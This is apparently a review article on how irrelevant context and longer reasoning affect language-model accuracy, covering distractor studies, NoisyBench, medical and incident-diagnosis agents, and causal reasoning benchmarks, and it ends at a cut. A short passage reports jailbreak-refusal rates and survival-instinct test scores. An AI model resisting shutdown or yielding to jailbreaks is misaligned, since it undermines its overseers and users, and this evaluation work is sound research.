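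With a budget of 16,384 tokens, Opus 4 answered 26. It started from the two games and soon reached the correct total, but then went back to the percentages, writing that "these precise numbers might be hinting at something more complex than just 2 games". It multiplied 13 by 2 to get 26, returned to the simple answer, and then went back to the percentages again. In its final answer, it justified 26 by saying that the number uses the 13 from the probability and the 2 from "divisible by 2", is even, and is less than 38, although 2 is also even and less than 38.

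This link is spurious because one step treats the chance that the games are imported as a factor in how many there are. The model also treated the word "calculate" as a cue to combine the numbers given. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw something similar when the word "discount" led models to multiply.

Gema and colleagues found the same sequence in other traces. The models were distracted early, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Longer reasoning gives a model more room for this. Counting two games takes one line, and after that only the irrelevant material is unused, so a model that keeps reasoning has little else to work on. Consistent with this account, reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell as the researchers added more distractors, although the counting never became harder.

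Trying to use all the available information can be reasonable because, as Gema and colleagues point out, people may want a model to consider everything they provide. A detail that looks minor in a medical history or a contract may decide the matter. In the counting questions, the model went wrong by considering a fact without being able to conclude that it had no bearing on the total.

The argument that a sensible reader would use the extra fact is weaker here than for some of the school problems. A 13% chance of being imported cannot be read as a count of 13, and Opus 4 gave the intended answer when it reasoned briefly. The friend's remarks do concern the number of games, though, and might make someone wonder whether the two games are the whole collection.

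### Questions that resemble famous puzzles

Models also seemed to treat a question as needing a difficult solution when its wording was familiar. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions that imitate well-known paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the task is to give the number of rooms. The answer is 1. The 50.7% comes from the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

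Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these questions as their reasoning budgets grew. Their responses typically first noted the resemblance to a known paradox, then applied that paradox's elaborate solution. The wording of the question itself is misleading here, rather than a distractor added to an otherwise ordinary problem.

Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra sentences made the famous paradox harder to recognise, so the model was more likely to answer the question it was asked. They conclude that OpenAI's models resist distractors but overfit to familiar framings. This is plausible, but the evidence for o3 is the pattern of scores, because OpenAI doesn't provide the raw reasoning that would show whether the model had recognised the paradox.

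### Predicting a student's grade

The counting questions are closer to riddles than to ordinary work, so Gema and colleagues also used records from a public survey of university students. Each record lists the student's:

- hours per day spent studying, sleeping, socialising, on extracurricular activities and on physical activity
- stress level
- gender

The model had to predict a grade from 0 to 10 for each of 500 test students. In the basic version, it saw only that student's record, with no examples of other students' grades.

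The researchers scored the predictions by their root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted grade − actual grade)²)

For example, suppose a model predicts 7.2 for a student who got 7.3, and 8.7 for one who got 8.0. The errors are 0.1 and 0.7, their squares are 0.01 and 0.49, and the average of the squares is 0.25. The RMSE is the square root of that, 0.5. This is higher than the plain average of the two errors, 0.4, because squaring gives the larger error more weight. A lower RMSE means the predictions are closer to the actual grades.

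Study time had the strongest correlation with actual grades, at 0.73 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Several other features had little or no correlation with grades. To see what the models relied on, Gema and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the *predicted* grades at each budget.

Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly well. As the reasoning budget grew, they followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and their error increased. This shift makes sense because it is a common idea that tired or stressed students do badly, and a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to bring that idea in. The idea may even be true, but sleep could affect a student's performance and still be a poor predictor in this group, where differences in study time have a much larger effect.

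One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and had 9.0 hours of physical activity. The actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 gave these predictions:

| Requested budget | Predicted grade | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,024 tokens | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 16,384 tokens | 5.0 | 2.3 |

In both pieces of reasoning, the model inferred from the nine hours of activity that the student might be an athlete in intensive training, and that exhaustion would lower the grade. With the larger budget, it called physical commitment "the primary barrier to academic success". Here the model made both errors described at the start, because it relied on a weak predictor and justified doing so with a causal story that nothing in the record supports.

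The record also contained evidence against this explanation. The model added up the five activities, got exactly 24 hours, and wrote that this made sense for a full day. The published records of other students also add up to exactly 24. "Physical activity" therefore looks like all the time left over after the other four categories were counted, with meals and travel included in it, rather than nine hours of sport.

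Because the hours add up to a fixed total, an extra hour in one category means an hour less in another, so predictions that depend on study time will also correlate with other features. The correlations show which features the predictions varied with, but they don't measure how much weight the model gave to each.

The example is also weaker evidence about length than it seems, because the printed reasoning for the 16,384-token budget is slightly shorter than the reasoning for the 1,024-token budget. It shows how one prediction changed when a larger budget was requested. The claim about longer reasoning depends on the averages over 500 students.

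Those averages differ by model. With requested budgets, the error clearly grew for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini. R1 also got worse, but it sometimes gave the student's identification number instead of a grade, and a few such answers could distort its average. Qwen3-32B improved, while Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend. In free answers, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly declined. Gema and colleagues counted a change in RMSE as a trend if it exceeded 0.05, a small amount on a ten-point scale, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

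### Why a few examples helped

Gema and colleagues then put the records and grades of 8 or 16 other students before the question. Every model's predictions improved, and only o3-mini's still got worse with longer reasoning. Opus 4's predictions now followed study hours at every reasoning budget.

The examples didn't explain how to predict a grade, so in the published traces the model looked for similar students among them. One test student studied for 9.5 hours a day, slept for 5.4 and reported high stress. Opus 4 matched her to an example student who studied for 9.4 hours, slept for 5.2, also reported high stress and had a grade of 8.98. It predicted 8.9 with a budget of 16,384 tokens and 8.7 without separate reasoning. Her actual grade was 8.98, so the prediction with the larger budget was closer.

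A comparison like this limits the effect of a model's general beliefs about sleep and stress. If those beliefs favor predicting a low grade for a stressed student, the examples can show that the most similar stressed student did well. The examples also show roughly what range the grades fall in, which a single record doesn't. Some of the improvement probably comes from this information about the range and is unrelated to irrelevant features.

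Examples can mislead when they come from a different group. Gema and colleagues built a version of the data with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses inside each subgroup. Study time and grades were positively correlated overall (0.63) but negatively correlated within each subgroup (about −0.96).

When the examples came from the test student's own subgroup, the RMSE was 0.2 to 0.25. It was 0.5 to 0.65 with examples from the whole population and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different subgroup. These errors stayed about the same from roughly 100 tokens of reasoning to 20,000. Adding examples stopped longer reasoning from making the predictions worse, but longer reasoning didn't help the models correct for unsuitable examples.

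### Tasks where longer reasoning did not hurt

Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to bring out the decline, so their results show that it can happen but not how common it is. They also report several tests in which it did not happen.

Gema and colleagues ran Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on GSM8K, two other sets of school arithmetic problems, and the GSM-IC problems with the most challenging kinds of irrelevant sentence. Accuracy hardly changed with the requested reasoning budget, which is evidence against a general rule that distractors do more harm as reasoning gets longer. However, the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, fewer than they used on Misleading Math, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of very long reasoning. Gema and colleagues also note that GSM-IC's distractors are simple facts, while theirs were meant to look harder than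 the question.

They also tested nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected problems on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. In one task, the model has to work with a redefined symbol, such as π = 462, and in another it has to repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly. More reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and all three models they tested got better at repeating the sentence. So longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on tasks where larger models do worse.

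The results on logic puzzles again depended on the method. These "zebra puzzles" give dozens of clues about people in a row and ask, for instance, which position a certain team's supporter is in. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini solved more of them with larger budgets, while the accuracy of Opus 4 rose, fell and then recovered. But in free answers, all nine models did worse the longer they reasoned. The shortest answers worked through the clues in order, and the longest ones tested one arrangement after another and went back over earlier deductions. Since larger budgets helped Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, their long free answers look like a sign that the models were already struggling.

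### Later work on length and errors

Later studies have found the same correlation in free answers on other tasks. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found that longer ones were less accurate at every level of difficulty. It suggests that poor early reasoning makes a model write more but leaves it unable to recover. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also describes this explanation, and another from earlier research in which a model reaches the right answer, checks it badly and replaces it with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts*, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, also links extended reasoning to abandoning correct answers. Opus 4 did this on the board game question, where it reached the correct answer, 2, at least twice before settling on 26.

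These explanations differ on whether stopping the model earlier would have prevented the wrong answer. It would have if the model reached a correct answer and then abandoned it, but not if the reasoning started badly, because the extra text would then be a result of the bad start.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that longer answers to the same question were less accurate, and proposed that length is a proxy for the share of the reasoning spent on failed attempts. Removing the failed attempts from a chain substantially improved accuracy. This is evidence that mistakes left in the text influence what the model writes afterwards, even once it has abandoned them. For the counting questions, it suggests that an abandoned calculation with the 13% could make the model more likely to return to it, although nobody seems to have tried deleting one.

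The decline in accuracy isn't universal even in free answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the answers to each question at the median length. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two halves were about equally accurate. The longer answers were less consistent, meaning that a larger share of the error came from the model giving different answers on different attempts rather than repeating the same wrong one. Requesting a larger budget made the errors slightly more consistent, so requested and observed length once again gave opposite results.

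The difficulty of a question for a particular model may explain some of this variation. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made almost no difference on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers, and fell when answers were much shorter or longer. Counting an apple and an orange should be easy, but with five number distractors R1 solved it only some of the time, so length would be expected to matter there.

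No one seems to have published a rerun of the counting or grade-prediction tasks on models released in 2026. The questions are public, and rerunning them with requested reasoning budgets would show whether the decline seen in the 2025 Claude models persists.

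## Irrelevant documents, chat history and tool output

The distractors in the arithmetic and counting problems were mostly a few sentences long. In everyday use, a model often receives much longer text, which nobody has selected for the question. A search tool returns documents that share words with a query but don't answer it, a long conversation includes remarks on other subjects, and a monitoring system passes on every alarm it raised. In *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), Seongyun Lee and colleagues studied such material with a benchmark called NoisyBench.

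### NoisyBench and its four settings

Lee and colleagues took questions from 11 existing datasets of four kinds:

- question answering from retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique)
- reasoning (the logic problems of BBEH-Mini, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and GPQA-Diamond's science questions)
- alignment (multiple-choice questions about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias)
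- tool use (the retail and airline parts of TauBench, in which the model serves a simulated customer)

Each setting has 2,766 examples. The clean setting has no distractor. The random-document setting adds 100 documents from an unrelated collection, and the random-chat setting adds 20 conversations that other people had with a chatbot. The last setting adds a hard negative. The question-answering datasets already included hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long ones for the reasoning and alignment questions. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, and all came before the question.

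The seven models tested date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced the strongest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published average fell from 77.8 on clean input to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chat history and 48.0 with hard negatives, which is 38% below the clean score.

The effect varied widely between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the mathematics competition, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can ignore the rest of the prompt. In MultihopRAG, the model has to find the answer in documents, and the hard negatives are more documents of the same kind.

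In a comparison of six Qwen3 models, larger models handled irrelevant context better, but the improvement levelled off. The clearest gain came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion performed almost identically.

### Checking the headline figures

The abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". The figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, and it depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which for n scores is

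H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate a harmonic mean. With hard negatives, the small model's score on the retail part of TauBench fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is 72% of the sum of all eleven reciprocals. Without that dataset, the relative drop in the harmonic mean is 51% instead of 80.6%.

Ordinary means, calculated from the published scores, give smaller drops for both models:

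| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmonic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, harmonic | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.8 | 80.2 | 32.4 | 48.5 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 74.2 | 11.6 | 36.2 |
| Random chat | 62.5 | 67.3 | 23.0 | 37.2 |
| Hard negative | 48.0 | 57.0 | 6.3 | 26.8 |

Hard negatives reduce the small model's ordinary mean score by 45% relative to its clean score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 29%. Random documents look twice as harmful to the small model as random chat under the harmonic mean, but the ordinary means for the two settings differ by only one point.

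The text also misreports the BBQ results. It says that random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and the full DeepSeek R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, and concludes that random text alone can make a model misaligned. In the results table, both low scores are in the hard-negative rows. Gemini scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chat, and R1 scored 87.0 and 85.0.

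Random text did have large effects on other alignment questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's survival-instinct score fell from 84.4 to 53.7 with random chat. But when random documents came first, it refused more jailbreak prompts (requests rewritten to get around a model's safeguards), an average of 49.0% compared with 38.1%. So the claim that random text is enough to bypass a model's guardrails is too general.

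The scoring rule is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right, unless the dataset had its own rule. Under that rule, random guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 90%, yet the small model scored 30.0 on the clean questions. The published numbers are therefore more likely to be single-attempt accuracy.

### Irrelevant text and plausible falsehoods

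A hard negative could mislead a model into using a true statement that is irrelevant to the question, as with the small kiwis, or into accepting a relevant statement that is false. NoisyBench doesn't separate these cases. Its prompt for writing hard negatives specifies text that is on the problem's topic but doesn't help answer it. A later prompt for checking the results requires distractors that are "factually false and distinct from the correct answer".

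Suppose a question asks for the main product of a chemical reaction, and an added document wrongly states that such reactions give a different product. A model that accepts this claim is right to treat the document as relevant but wrong to rely on it. A filter that removed only irrelevant text would keep the document, so the model would have to check the claim against another source or its own knowledge.

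The distinction may matter most for BBQ. Many of its questions describe two people and give too little information to decide between them, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. A model could mistake a long document on the same theme for the missing information.

Random documents and chats are a better test of relevance because they concern other subjects. But they also make the prompt thousands of tokens longer, so comparing the results with those for clean input can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Lee and colleagues combined different kinds of distractor while keeping their total length constant. The combinations that included hard negatives did more harm than the one that didn't, so length alone can't explain the results.

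Earlier messages in a conversation usually matter to later ones, so a model serving a customer would normally be right to consider them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's retail score on TauBench fell from 74.8 to 40.0 with random chat, but only to 70.4 with random documents.

### Why tools helped on clean input and hurt on noisy input

Lee and colleagues also turned the reasoning models into agents, which choose and call tools over several steps. The tools included a document retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the same models without tools on clean input, but worse in all three noisy settings.

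Agents gain on clean input because a calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes and a retriever can supply a missing fact. The paper offers three explanations for the loss. Agents tend to treat tool output and other context as reliable, a conclusion based on a distractor becomes part of the context for later steps, and a distractor can affect which tool the agent calls and what it looks up.

These effects can reinforce one another. For example, an agent might have to find the year a bridge opened when its prompt includes a document about a similarly named bridge. If it searches for the wrong bridge, the retriever returns more documents about that bridge, and the next step begins with more apparent support for the mistake. A model without tools might make the same mistake, but it wouldn't retrieve more documents that seem to support it.

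This account is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the agents did worse. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by removing the distractor after an agent's first search and checking whether the agent recovers.

### Longer answers and attention to distractors

Gema and colleagues drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Lee and colleagues repeated this with clean input and with hard negatives. On clean input, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on Musique and the retail part of TauBench. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model compared.

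The reversal on Musique and TauBench suggests that models used the extra length differently when a hard negative was present. The paper describes longer reasoning as harmful, but the experiment had no requested budgets, and the models chose how long to reason. The objection to Gema and colleagues' free answers therefore applies here too.

To look inside a model, Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the Misleading Math questions and measured its attention to the distractors. Attention is the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of the text. For the token at position i, each attention unit gives every earlier token j a weight aᵢⱼ. The weights add up to 1, and the unit's output is

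outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a list of numbers that the model has computed from token j. When the model answered incorrectly, it gave the distractors much more weight than when it answered correctly.

A high weight shows that the unit drew on that position, but not that this changed the answer. vⱼ may contribute little, or later layers may cancel its effect. Information also moves between positions from layer to layer, so a high weight on a later token can draw in information from the distractor. As the paper acknowledges, a model may also attend to a distractor in the process of ruling it out.

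The number of distractors may also confound the comparison between right and wrong answers. Misleading Math questions with more distractors have more distractor text to attend to, and models get them wrong more often. Unless the comparison held the number of distractors constant, attention to distractors would be correlated with wrong answers even if it had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the distractor and checking whether the wrong answer became right would provide stronger evidence.

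### Irrelevant remarks in clinical questions

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one sentence to questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote each sentence around a medical term from one of the wrong answer options. In one version, the sentence used the term in a non-medical sense, such as "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". In the other, it attributed a health problem to a relative, a pet or another third party.

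Accuracy fell by between 2.2% and 17.8% with the non-medical remarks and by between 1.3% and 17.9% with the remarks about others (apparently in percentage points). General-purpose open models lost almost 11 points on average in both versions, and proprietary models lost just under 4. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, were among the most robust. Neither further training on medical text nor an instruction to ignore irrelevant information made a significant difference overall, although a similar instruction had helped on GSM-IC.

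GPT-4o drew clearly spurious links in two of its answers. One question is about the virus causing a boy's painful urination and red urine. In the added sentence, the boy jokingly compares the plot of a detective story to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a direct clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, even though it noted that the virus it had in mind doesn't typically cause urinary infections. The other question is about a drowsy man who smells of alcohol. His aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o used this as evidence that the man had low blood sugar too.

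In the first answer, GPT-4o repeatedly called the joke a "hint". Exam questions often contain hints, so the model may have been reasoning about the question's author as well as the patient. That explanation is less convincing in the case of the aunt's friend, because a clue about somebody else's blood sugar is not evidence about the man's. Vishwanath and colleagues argue that clinicians can filter out such details, but they report no scores for clinicians on the altered questions.

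Each irrelevant remark also repeats a term from a wrong option, which draws attention to that option. Comparing these remarks with equally irrelevant ones that don't mention any option would show how much of the loss comes from this cue.

Text that looked useful could also reduce accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues gave models excerpts retrieved from a standard textbook, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, and most models became less accurate, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3% to a gain of 1.9%. The excerpts were reliable, so false information is unlikely to explain the losses.

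### Unrelated events in the diagnosis of software failures

Large online services consist of many small programs that call one another. When one fails, the programs that depend on it also raise alarms, while others may be reporting old or unrelated problems. An engineer has to work out which event is the root cause.

An agent can mistake an earlier event for the cause of a later one. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex was asked for the root cause of an incident that had not occurred, it attributed refused connections in a shop's checkout logs to another component's restart 74 minutes before. The example comes from *Causely* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of its own product, so it is weak evidence of how often this error happens.

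In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the alarms from a single known fault and a map of the system's components, and required them to propose three causes. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the reasoning records for 16 kinds of error, including "spurious causal attribution", a causal claim that neither the alarms nor the map supported. It was in the group of four errors with the highest average frequency, along with invented evidence, weak evidence and events in the wrong order. Requiring three causes may have raised these counts, since Riddell and colleagues saw models propose a second or third explanation with little evidence.

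Their comparison of workflows partly agrees with the NoisyBench agent results. On one of the two systems, the best model, Qwen3-32B, included the correct fault and location among its three proposals 36% of the time in a single pass, 35% when it alternated between reasoning and tools, and 30% when it planned its tool use in advance. Leaving out the alarms derived from records of requests between components often improved the diagnosis, even though those alarms contained information about the fault. The models had focused on which component called which and neglected other connections, such as two components running on the same machine.

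A more precise count comes from Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*. They used 500 incidents in a train-ticket booking system, each with a known injected fault, and established by hand how the fault had spread. An agent called ThinkDepth.ai identified the faulty component in 90.0% of incidents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79.2% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus. Two of the researchers then classified the errors in all 154 failed runs. Four of their categories concern the choice of a cause:

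| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with the period before the incident, so an old signal counted as evidence | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Most conspicuous component blamed, though it was a victim of the fault | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| A spike shared by many components treated as unique to one | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| No check that the proposed cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |

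These are shares of failed runs, and one run can appear in several rows. Across all 500 incidents, Sonnet skipped the comparison with the earlier period and gave a wrong diagnosis in 2.6% of runs, and Qwen did so in 10.8%. This row comes closest to counting runs that blamed an unrelated event, but it includes every failed run that skipped the comparison, whether or not the run named the old signal as the cause. A victim of the fault is related to the incident, so an agent that blames it has mistaken an effect for a cause.

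In an incident on another system, the fault was a slow disk on a storage machine. The agent focused on an advertising service, which was always noisy, and never examined the storage machines. Checking the service's earlier behavior could have shown that it was already noisy before the incident.

A correct diagnosis could still include wrong causal links. Lu and colleagues compared the agent's account of how the fault spread with their own, using

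Edge F1 = 2 × (links in both accounts) / (links in the agent's account + links in the true account)

which is 1 for a perfect match. Even when the agent named the right component, the average was only 0.67 with Sonnet and 0.66 with Qwen. An evaluation that scored only the named component would miss these errors.

Failed runs also took more steps than successful ones (38.2 compared with 30.5 for Sonnet). The two groups consist of different incidents, so the harder incidents may have needed more steps and produced more errors.

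Lu and colleagues then gave the agent a profile of the available data and instructions to look for the errors they had found. On 400 incidents from a different system, this raised accuracy with ByteDance's Doubao model from 43.5% to 52.5%, averaged over five runs. The agent also used more tokens, but the extra tokens can't explain the whole gain, because a version with the instructions and no data profile used even more and reached only 47.6%. In a separate test on 57 incidents with six agents and two models, most of the errors became less common, but the rate of misreading what a signal meant went from 11.8% to 13.6%.

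## Questions with a common cause or a common effect

When a confounder may have produced a correlation, a model has to work out whether the correlation remains among cases with the same value of the confounder. It can't just ignore the correlation, as it could ignore an irrelevant alarm.

### A correlation with no effect behind it

Suppose Z is present in half of all cases. When Z is present, X and Y each occur with probability 0.8, and when Z is absent, each occurs with probability 0.2. X does not affect Y, and among cases with the same Z the two occur independently. The expected counts in 1,000 cases are:

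| | Cases | Cases with Y | Share with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z present, X present | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Z present, X absent | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Z absent, X present | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Z absent, X absent | 400 | 80 | 20% |

X is present in 500 cases, and Y occurs in 320 + 20 = 340 of them, or 68%. Among the 500 cases without X, Y occurs in 80 + 80 = 160, or 32%. Anyone who recorded only X and Y would find Y more than twice as common when X is present. But within each level of Z, Y is equally common with and without X. The overall gap of 36 percentage points arises because Z is present in 80% of the cases with X and only 20% of those without it.

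The adjustment formula corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of Z:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to the value x rather than just observing it. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 whether X is set to present or absent, so setting X has no effect on the outcome. The raw figure of 68% comes from weighting the same two rates by the share of Z among cases that happen to have X, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2.

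The formula is reliable if Z meets the back-door criterion, which requires that Z not be an effect of X and that it block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. If the records omit a second common cause, the formula still gives a number, but it is generally wrong. Usually no one can detect this omission from the records alone, so whoever does the calculation has to argue from other knowledge that Z is enough.

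With a collider, the same kind of adjustment creates an error. Suppose 1,000 children apply to a school. Half are good at maths and half are good at music, and the two talents are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 250 children. The school admits the 750 who have at least one talent. Of the admitted pupils who are good at maths, 50% are also good at music, compared with 100% of those who aren't good at maths, since they needed a talent for music to be admitted. A model that saw only the school's records could write that being good at maths makes children less likely to be good at music. Among all 1,000 applicants, 50% are good at music whether or not they are good at maths.

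### Leading a model through a formal procedure

Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced two benchmarks for this kind of reasoning in 2023. One of them, CLadder, describes a small causal graph in words in each question. The questions also supply the probabilities needed, as Leban, Saarinen and Sun note in *CausalDS* (2026), so the solver's task is to choose the right formula and fill it in. GPT-4 answered only 64% correctly, and Chang and Geng report in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) that its failures were concentrated on questions about interventions.

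Corr2Cause has more than 200,000 examples, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). The examples use letters instead of real events, so they can't be answered from general knowledge. Each example has a list of which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a possible causal relation. The relation counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

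Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, C must be their common effect, so "A causes C" is valid. Now suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent among cases with the same C. The graphs A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B all fit. A causes C in only one of them, so the claim is invalid, although the correlation between A and C may be as strong as in the first case.

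About 85% of the proposed relations are invalid, so a model that rejected everything would be 85% accurate. Researchers therefore use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted relations that are valid, and recall is the share of valid relations that the model accepts. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that some older language models tended to reject every relation, which left their F1 well under 5%.

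GPT-4 scored 29.1%, not far above the 20.4% expected from random guessing. Further training raised the score of a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, to 94.7%, but that fell to 55.5% when the researchers paraphrased the questions, apparently because the model had learned more about the wording than about the inference.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried reasoning models and led them through the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method for recovering causal graphs from independence statements. It has four stages:

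1. Link every pair of correlated variables, then remove the link between any two that some statement describes as independent.
2. Find each pair of unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If the neighbour played no part in making them independent, it is a collider, and both arrows point into it.
3. Add any further arrows that follow because the alternative would create a loop or a new collider.
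4. Check whether the proposed relation holds in every graph that remains possible.

They first put all four stages in one prompt, then gave each stage its own prompt and passed the result to the next. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Model (2025) | One prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter distilled version | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

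Written steps helped here because each stage has a definite output that somebody can check, and no stage allows for adding a cause just because it sounds plausible. Both o3-mini and the full R1 carried out the first stage perfectly and the second almost perfectly, and made most of their mistakes in the last two.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the extra computation. With four prompts, o3-mini used about 11,000 tokens per question instead of 4,000, and R1 used 25,000 instead of 8,000. The improvement over GPT-4 could also come from the newer kind of model, the prompt that names the algorithm, or both.

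Prompting models to reason step by step helped much less than using a reasoning model. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, a longer thesis on the same work, Kadziolka (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B and models of the GPT-4 series for chains of thought on the first stage alone. Their performance dropped steeply as the graphs grew. In the shorter study, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar examined about 100 examples in which Llama had made a mistake at this stage. The links it got wrong had fewer independence statements about them (2.9 on average) than the links it got right (4.1). A single statement is enough to remove a link, but Llama seems to have treated each statement as evidence to weigh instead of applying that rule.

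### CausalFlip: similar questions with opposite answers

Real events bring back the general knowledge that Corr2Cause removes. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, built yes-or-no questions from triples of events, without any story or patient counts. In one triple, X is umbrella sales, Y is traffic jams and Z is the monsoon season. It produces two questions:

- Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season? (No)
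- Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

If every triple worked this way, a model could learn to answer "no" whenever it saw the first wording, so half the triples have the opposite structure. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed, and "city budget week" affects neither, so the two answers swap. Wang and colleagues also varied the phrasing and built similar sets for chains (X → Y → Z, where the false claim is that X affects Z directly) and colliders. The collider set tests only whether the model recognises that two causes of the same event don't cause each other, not the selection effect in the school example.

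One question from each pair went into the training data and the other into the test. A model that answered each test question by copying the answer to its partner would get every one wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: the original, one trained on answers alone, and two trained with written reasoning. For the confounder questions, the reasoning was a fixed sentence such as "adjusting for Z closes the backdoor between X and Y". In explicit training, the model had to learn the whole sentence and the answer. In implicit training, the researchers gradually stopped scoring the model on the reasoning, starting with the earliest tokens, but kept scoring it on the answer.

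They then repeated both kinds of reasoning training with a passage of causally irrelevant text in front of the reasoning. Accuracy on 1,000 test questions of each kind, in per cent, was:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Explicit reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Implicit reasoning | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
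| Explicit, irrelevant text first | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Implicit, irrelevant text first | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

Training on written reasoning helped far more than training on answers alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor answers-only results to reliance on similar wording, but a model that consistently followed the partner question's wording would have scored well below 50%. The answers-only model scored 52.4% on confounders, so it seems to have learned very little from the answers.

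The set sentence probably helps by making the model classify the structure of the three events before it answers. The formal language adds nothing beyond that classification. CausalFlip has no data on umbrellas or traffic, so a model that writes that adjusting for Z closes the back door hasn't adjusted for anything. Wang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show how often the sentence fitted the events.

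The irrelevant text lowered scores by an average of 16.1 percentage points with explicit training and 9.2 with implicit training. On chain questions, the explicitly trained model scored lower than the untrained one. Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit chains of thought depend more on surface wording.

A simpler explanation may be the order of the text. Implicit training drops the earliest tokens first, and the irrelevant passage came before the causal reasoning, so the method stopped training the model on the passage before it dropped anything useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that this schedule may teach a model to ignore the passage. The explicitly trained model presumably had to keep learning to write it. The test therefore differs from GSM-IC or NoisyBench, where the distractor is in the prompt and the model only has to leave it out.

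### CausalT5k: three kinds of causal question

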